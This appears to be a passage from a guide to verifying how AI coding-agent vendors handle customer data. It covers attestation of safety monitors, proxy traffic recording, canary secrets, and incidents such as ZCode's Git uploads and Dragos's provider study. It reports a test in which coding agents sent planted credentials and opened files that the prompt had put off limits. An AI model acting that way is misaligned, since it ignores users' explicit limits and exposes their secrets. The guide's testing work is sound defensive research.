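The comparison is informative only if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who builds the published source code gets exactly the same program. A customer could then check that the monitor outputs only a category and severity. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, argues in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that it may therefore be unnecessary to choose between verifiability and privacy.

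Both vendors have worked on this technology. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out principles for running models inside TEEs. Tetali, who leads a team at OpenAI that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such technology gives stronger and more auditable guarantees than policy alone. But OpenAI's August preview and Anthropic's September announcement don't promise customers attestation, so a customer should ask whether it is available.

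Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are difficult because any change to the monitor changes its hash. A vendor that discovers a new kind of attack will want to update the monitor within hours, but outside experts may need weeks to inspect the new version.

Attestation can have flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes one in WhatsApp's private AI processing that could have let an attacker reuse an old attestation report. Meta, WhatsApp's owner, fixed it by tying each report to a specific connection. Before launch, Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues the auditors found and partly addressed four. It left the other eight, which were minor, unfixed and explained why.

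Even flawless attestation shows only which program is running, not whether it recognises misbehaviour. Measuring that requires test sessions with known answers. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. If these evaluators include PSP, they could measure how many bad sessions it misses and how many innocent ones it flags. No single customer has enough known cases to do this.

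## Testing whether a tool follows its data policy

A customer can test the program that runs on its own machines, even though it can't look inside the vendor's monitor. The online shop could find out in a day or two whether a coding agent sends only what its documentation describes. Checking what the vendor does with the data afterwards is much harder.

| Step | What it can show | What it leaves open |
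|---|---|---|
| 1. List the documented routes and the setting that controls each | Gaps and contradictions in the documentation | Whether the documentation is accurate |
| 2. Run the agent on an invented project and record its traffic | What the tool sent, when, and to which server | What happened on the server |
| 3. Repeat with each setting off | Whether the setting stops that route | Other versions and other kinds of account |
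| 4. Plant canary secrets | That someone used the data | Nearly everything, if nobody uses them |
| 5. Ask the vendor for a copy of the data, then for deletion | What the vendor admits to holding | Whether it has other copies |

A failed test is much more informative than a passed one. Testers can prove that a tool uploads data by recording a single upload, but they can't prove that the vendor deletes anything, however many sessions they run without finding a violation.

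### Recording what leaves the machine

The tester needs a machine with no real data on it, such as a virtual machine, and the same kind of account her colleagues use. The agent encrypts its traffic, so she routes it through an intercepting proxy, which decrypts each message, saves a copy, encrypts it again and forwards it. The test machine must trust the proxy's certificate.

Some programs ignore the proxy, so the tester should also block every connection that bypasses it. Others accept only the vendor's own certificate, so the proxy can't read their traffic, but the tester can still record where the data went and how much was sent.

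It helps to put a different random string in each part of the project:

| Where the string is | What it suggests if it turns up in the traffic |
|---|---|
| `config/test.env`, which the task needs | Ordinary inference traffic |
| The pricing code, which the task doesn't need | The agent read widely, or the tool uploaded the project |
| A file that she deleted several commits ago | The tool uploaded the project's Git history, unless the agent searched it |
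| A file outside the project | The agent or the tool went beyond its directory |

The local transcript usually shows whether the agent or the tool was responsible. If the agent opened the pricing code, the transcript contains a tool call for it. If there is no such call, the tool probably sent the file by itself.

Searching for these strings fails if the tool compresses or encrypts its uploads. The tester can work around this by adding a 200 MB file of random data, which barely compresses. If an upload then grows by about 200 MB, it almost certainly includes the file.

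Traffic volume alone revealed a large upload by Grok Build, xAI's command-line coding agent. *What xAI Grok Build CLI actually sends to xAI*, published by the researcher cereblab in July 2026, analyzed traffic from version 0.2.93. With a 12 GB repository, the agent sent 192 KB to the model and 5.10 GB to xAI's storage, according to a summary by Codely, which runs programming courses. The upload included the whole Git history. Turning off "Improve the model" didn't stop the upload, although a careful reader might have taken that setting to cover only training.

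The tester should turn off one setting at a time and run several sessions for each. If a tool uploads something in one session out of ten, a tester who runs ten sessions has a 35% chance of never seeing the upload (0.9¹⁰). The tester should also repeat the test after updates, since a new version can add another way to upload data.

### How readily agents send planted secrets

Roleke (2025), in *LLM Coding Agents Are Munching Your Secrets*, used a similar setup to test Codex and Claude Code. He generated realistic fake credentials for six open-source projects and put them where each project normally keeps real ones. He then ran the agents with five prompts in containers, behind a proxy that logged every outgoing message.

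| What the prompt asked for | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Help with setting up the project | Every agent sent at least one secret from every project, on every run |
| Invent a task and carry it out | They sent fewer, and on one project GPT-5-nano and Claude sent none |
| Add a small feature | Much the same as for the invented task |
| Help with setup, without leaking secrets | Claude sent more secrets than for the first prompt |
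| Add a small feature, leak nothing, and never open `.env` or `.yml` files | They still read files that the prompt had put off limits |

Six projects and five prompts aren't enough to estimate how often this happens in ordinary work. Two of the prompts asked for help with setup, which normally involves reading the configuration. The models date from autumn 2025, and newer ones may be more careful. Roleke cofounded a company that sells a gateway for removing secrets from prompts, so he has an interest in alarming results. However, he published his code and data for others to check.

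Roleke counts a secret as leaked if it reached the vendor in inference traffic. His test doesn't show that anyone misused a secret. The last prompt is the most useful for a company, because it suggests that a written instruction won't reliably keep an agent out of a file. Blocking access to the file, or keeping live credentials out of the project, is safer.

### ZCode's repository uploads

ZCode is a desktop coding agent from Z.ai, a Chinese company formerly called Zhipu. In September 2026, a developer who writes as Ferstar noticed unusual disk use and traced it to ZCode. He found a 313 MB encrypted snapshot of a commercial project waiting to be uploaded to Alibaba's cloud storage.

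Stan (2026) reports in *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history* that one ZCode snapshot covered 42,411 files and that Git data made up 86.6% of it. ZCode had tried to upload this snapshot 564 times and failed each time, so it never left his machine. A much smaller snapshot, of a public repository with 538 files, did reach the server.

Git history can be more sensitive than the current files because it still contains deleted data, such as a password that the shop removed from its configuration last year.

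The uploads were separate from inference traffic. ZCode prepared a snapshot before each prompt and when it updated Repo Wiki, a feature that writes a guide to a codebase. Z.ai traced the uploads to its repository-indexing feature, which was used for Repo Wiki and for restoring earlier versions. Stan (2026) reports in *Only Z.ai can open the code Z.ai uploaded* that the feature was on by default and that Ferstar found no button for turning it off.

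Turning off ZCode's `repoSnapshotIndexingEnabled` setting may not have stopped uploads. Novaknown's *ZCode Could Send Your Git History to Z.AI* (2026) describes a user's report that Alibaba's storage had accepted uploads while the setting was `false`. The maintainer of a related community project found snapshot files from 12 workspaces and records of ten uploads that the server had confirmed. These are individual users' reports, and nobody seems to have independently reproduced the one about the setting. Repeating a session with the setting off, as in step 3, can test such a report.

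Chengming Technology accused ZCode of uploading six of the company's workspaces, including database passwords and employees' personal information, but later retracted the complaint, citing "wrong evidence". *Your AI Coding Assistant Has the Keys to the Repo* (Smith, 2026) describes the retraction, drawing on Reuters' reporting.

#### Why Ferstar couldn't open the archive

ZCode encrypted the files in each snapshot with a symmetric key, which can both encrypt and decrypt data, then encrypted that key with Z.ai's public key. Only someone with the matching private key, which Z.ai kept on its own servers, could recover the files.

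This encryption protects an upload well against thieves. But Ferstar couldn't open an archive of his own project on his own disk, and a proxy would have recorded only its size and destination. Unencrypted lists of Git files that ZCode had also left on the community maintainer's machine revealed some of the contents. A vendor can avoid this problem by letting the user read each bundle before the tool encrypts it.

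The private key also gave Z.ai sole control of the evidence about its server. On September 18, the company apologised and said that it destroyed uploaded data as soon as it generated a wiki page. Users couldn't verify this claim, which didn't clearly cover the snapshots ZCode made before ordinary prompts.

#### Z.ai's response and the retest

On September 21, Z.ai published ZCode's source code and released version 3.14.0 without Repo Wiki or the uploads. It also said that it had kept none of the code and had never trained models on it. Two organisations checked parts of this at Z.ai's request, according to the full statement in 杨 (2026), in *智谱 ZCode 官宣开源*:

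- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which is affiliated with China's industry ministry, found no data in the storage bucket and confirmed that version 3.14.0 no longer made or uploaded snapshots.
- NSFOCUS, a security company, confirmed that Z.ai had deleted the bucket and everything in it. It found no remaining function that could trigger a snapshot or send files out.

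Ferstar then rechecked ZCode himself and agreed that the upload code was gone. He also noticed that the public repository had only two commits, so nobody outside Z.ai can use it to trace when the upload code first appeared or how it changed.

**There is fairly good evidence that ZCode has stopped uploading repositories, but only weak evidence about what happened to the copies it had already uploaded.** An empty bucket doesn't show whether anyone read or copied the data before Z.ai deleted it. Users wanted the bucket deleted, but deleting it may also have removed the best evidence of what it had held. A record of every access to the bucket would have been more informative, if Z.ai had kept one and let the auditors examine it.

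### Two million prompts with fake secrets

Recording a tool's traffic can't show what happens to data after it reaches the vendor's server. Canary secrets sometimes can, as Moore (2026) demonstrated on a large scale in *Three breaches, endless leaks*. Moore is chief research officer at the security company Dragos, and his team sent nearly two million prompts containing canaries to widely used AI services. *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that they did this between July and November 2026.

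The canaries included Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys for an empty account, along with unique web addresses, hostnames and passwords. Each appeared in only one prompt, so if someone used a key, the team could tell which prompt it had come from and which route that prompt had taken.

*Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) traced about 2,000 routes from customer to model. Every company along a route can read the whole prompt. Some routes went through routers such as OpenRouter, which forward each request to one of many inference providers (companies that run the models). Others went through marketplaces, where the cheapest seller gets the request. The study reports that one router was passing requests to a marketplace it hadn't disclosed, and that several hundred routes went through a system nobody could identify.

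| What Dragos found | What it says about zero data retention (ZDR) |
|---|---|
| Intruders had taken prompts from at least three providers | Little, because an intruder can copy a prompt while the provider is processing it |
| Resellers in a marketplace could log customers' prompts, and some apparently tried the credentials | A promise by the first company doesn't control the later ones |
| One Chinese lab's systems opened links from about two-thirds of the prompts marked ZDR or "no data collection" | The lab's systems held on to at least part of some prompts |

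None of the three breached providers knew until Dragos told them, and the earliest breach dated from mid-July. Attackers tried some of the AWS keys within hours. McDaniel estimates that they stole a couple of hundred keys and tried to use them tens of thousands of times. He works for GitGuardian, which sells a tool for keeping secrets out of prompts, so his employer benefits from his conclusion that ZDR is only "a promise, not a control". But customers who have no way of checking ZDR do have to treat it as a promise.

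An opened link doesn't prove that a person read the prompt, because software can also open links. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that on November 24 the Chinese AI company MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored the links in logs and opened some automatically. Some of these requests were marked ZDR (zero data retention). MiniMax said it had since disabled this on the forwarding routes it had confirmed, and had found no sign that prompts or replies had reached outsiders.

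#### What this means for the large laboratories

Dragos didn't name the three breached providers, and its results don't establish whether Anthropic or OpenAI follows its ZDR terms. It recorded large US providers opening links after a request, so some system had kept the address at least briefly. The links could have been opened by a security check like MiniMax's. Such a check would break a ZDR commitment only if the request was under ZDR and no exception covered the check.

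The absence of a canary alert doesn't show that a provider follows its data policy, because the provider could store every prompt for years, against that policy, without anyone trying a planted key. A stolen prompt also doesn't prove that the provider had stored it. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, quotes the remark that a privacy flag "doesn't help when the attacker is already inside".

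According to Dragos, sending requests directly to the provider exposes data the least, short of running the model oneself. A developer might instead connect her coding agent to a router to save money. The agent resends the conversation with each call, and the router can choose a different provider each time, so several companies could receive a database password that appears in it.

OpenRouter reacted quickly, announcing in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers and removed 125 endpoints, each a provider's entry point for one model, from its ZDR list. Some of these removals were precautionary. OpenRouter is also adapting Dragos's method for continuous use and will require validation before it restores an endpoint. A router is well placed to do this because it sends enough traffic to test many providers and can stop sending them business.

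#### Planting canaries at the shop

A single company can use the same method, but a few canaries probably won't catch a theft. About one in 10,000 of Dragos's prompts led to the use of a stolen key. At that rate, the company would need about 30,000 canaries for a 95% chance of at least one alert. The actual number needed depends heavily on the route, because the thefts came from a small number of providers.

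The frequency of test prompts also matters. At one provider, intruders took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods. A monthly test prompt would almost certainly miss a period lasting an hour, but an hourly one would catch it, and the shop could automate hourly prompts cheaply.

The shop must be able to detect when someone uses a canary. An invented database password like `heron-5521-quay` is useful only if it opens a decoy database that records login attempts. The shop should keep each canary in just one place. If the same fake key is on the developer's laptop and in a prompt, an alert could mean that someone broke into the laptop.

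### Asking the vendor what it holds

The tester now has an exact record of what the tool sent, so she can ask the vendor what data it holds and check whether the answer is complete. If she used a personal test account in the EU, she can request a copy of her personal data, and the vendor normally has a month to reply. A business customer would usually have to request the data under its contract.

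Suppose the proxy recorded a feedback bundle on June 1, but the vendor's reply includes only the ordinary conversation. Either the vendor has deleted the bundle or its search missed it. The tester can give the vendor the bundle's ID and ask which happened.

She then asks for deletion, waits until the promised period has passed, and requests another copy. If the session is still there, the vendor has failed the test. If it is gone, the vendor may have deleted it or only removed it from the system that answers such requests. Backups and copies in a bug tracker are easy to miss. A written confirmation doesn't prove deletion, but the vendor has a reason to check properly before giving one, because a false statement could bring legal penalties.

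### What audits, source code and access logs add

An auditor can look at storage that customers never see. ZCode's auditors arrived after the clean-up, so they could confirm only that the bucket was empty and the new version safe. A better audit of deletion would start before the deadline:

1. Customers run 20 sessions with known random strings, on accounts that the vendor can't recognise as tests.
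2. The vendor's retention period ends.
3. The customers give the auditor the session IDs and the strings.
4. The auditor searches the vendor's storage for them, including backups and feedback systems.

If the vendor fails to delete one session in ten, an auditor who checks 20 sessions that should have been deleted has an 88% chance of finding at least one that remains. The vendor could still hide a copy from the auditor, but most failures to delete are probably oversights, which this test is good at finding.

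If a tool's client is open source, anyone can read the code to check what it sends. Codex's code, for example, shows what a feedback report contains, including in cases that a traffic test might never trigger. A complete commit history also shows when a vendor changed something, but ZCode's history has only two commits, too few to show this. A reproducible build or a traffic test is still needed to check that the published code matches the program people install. The client's code also doesn't show what happens on the vendor's servers.

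Access logs record who opened a stored transcript. They are more useful combined with canaries. If someone uses a key that the shop planted in one session, the shop can check the log for who had opened that session beforehand. An entry gives investigators a name to start with. If there isn't one, the thief may have taken the key at another point on the transcript's route, or reached the transcript in a way the log doesn't record.
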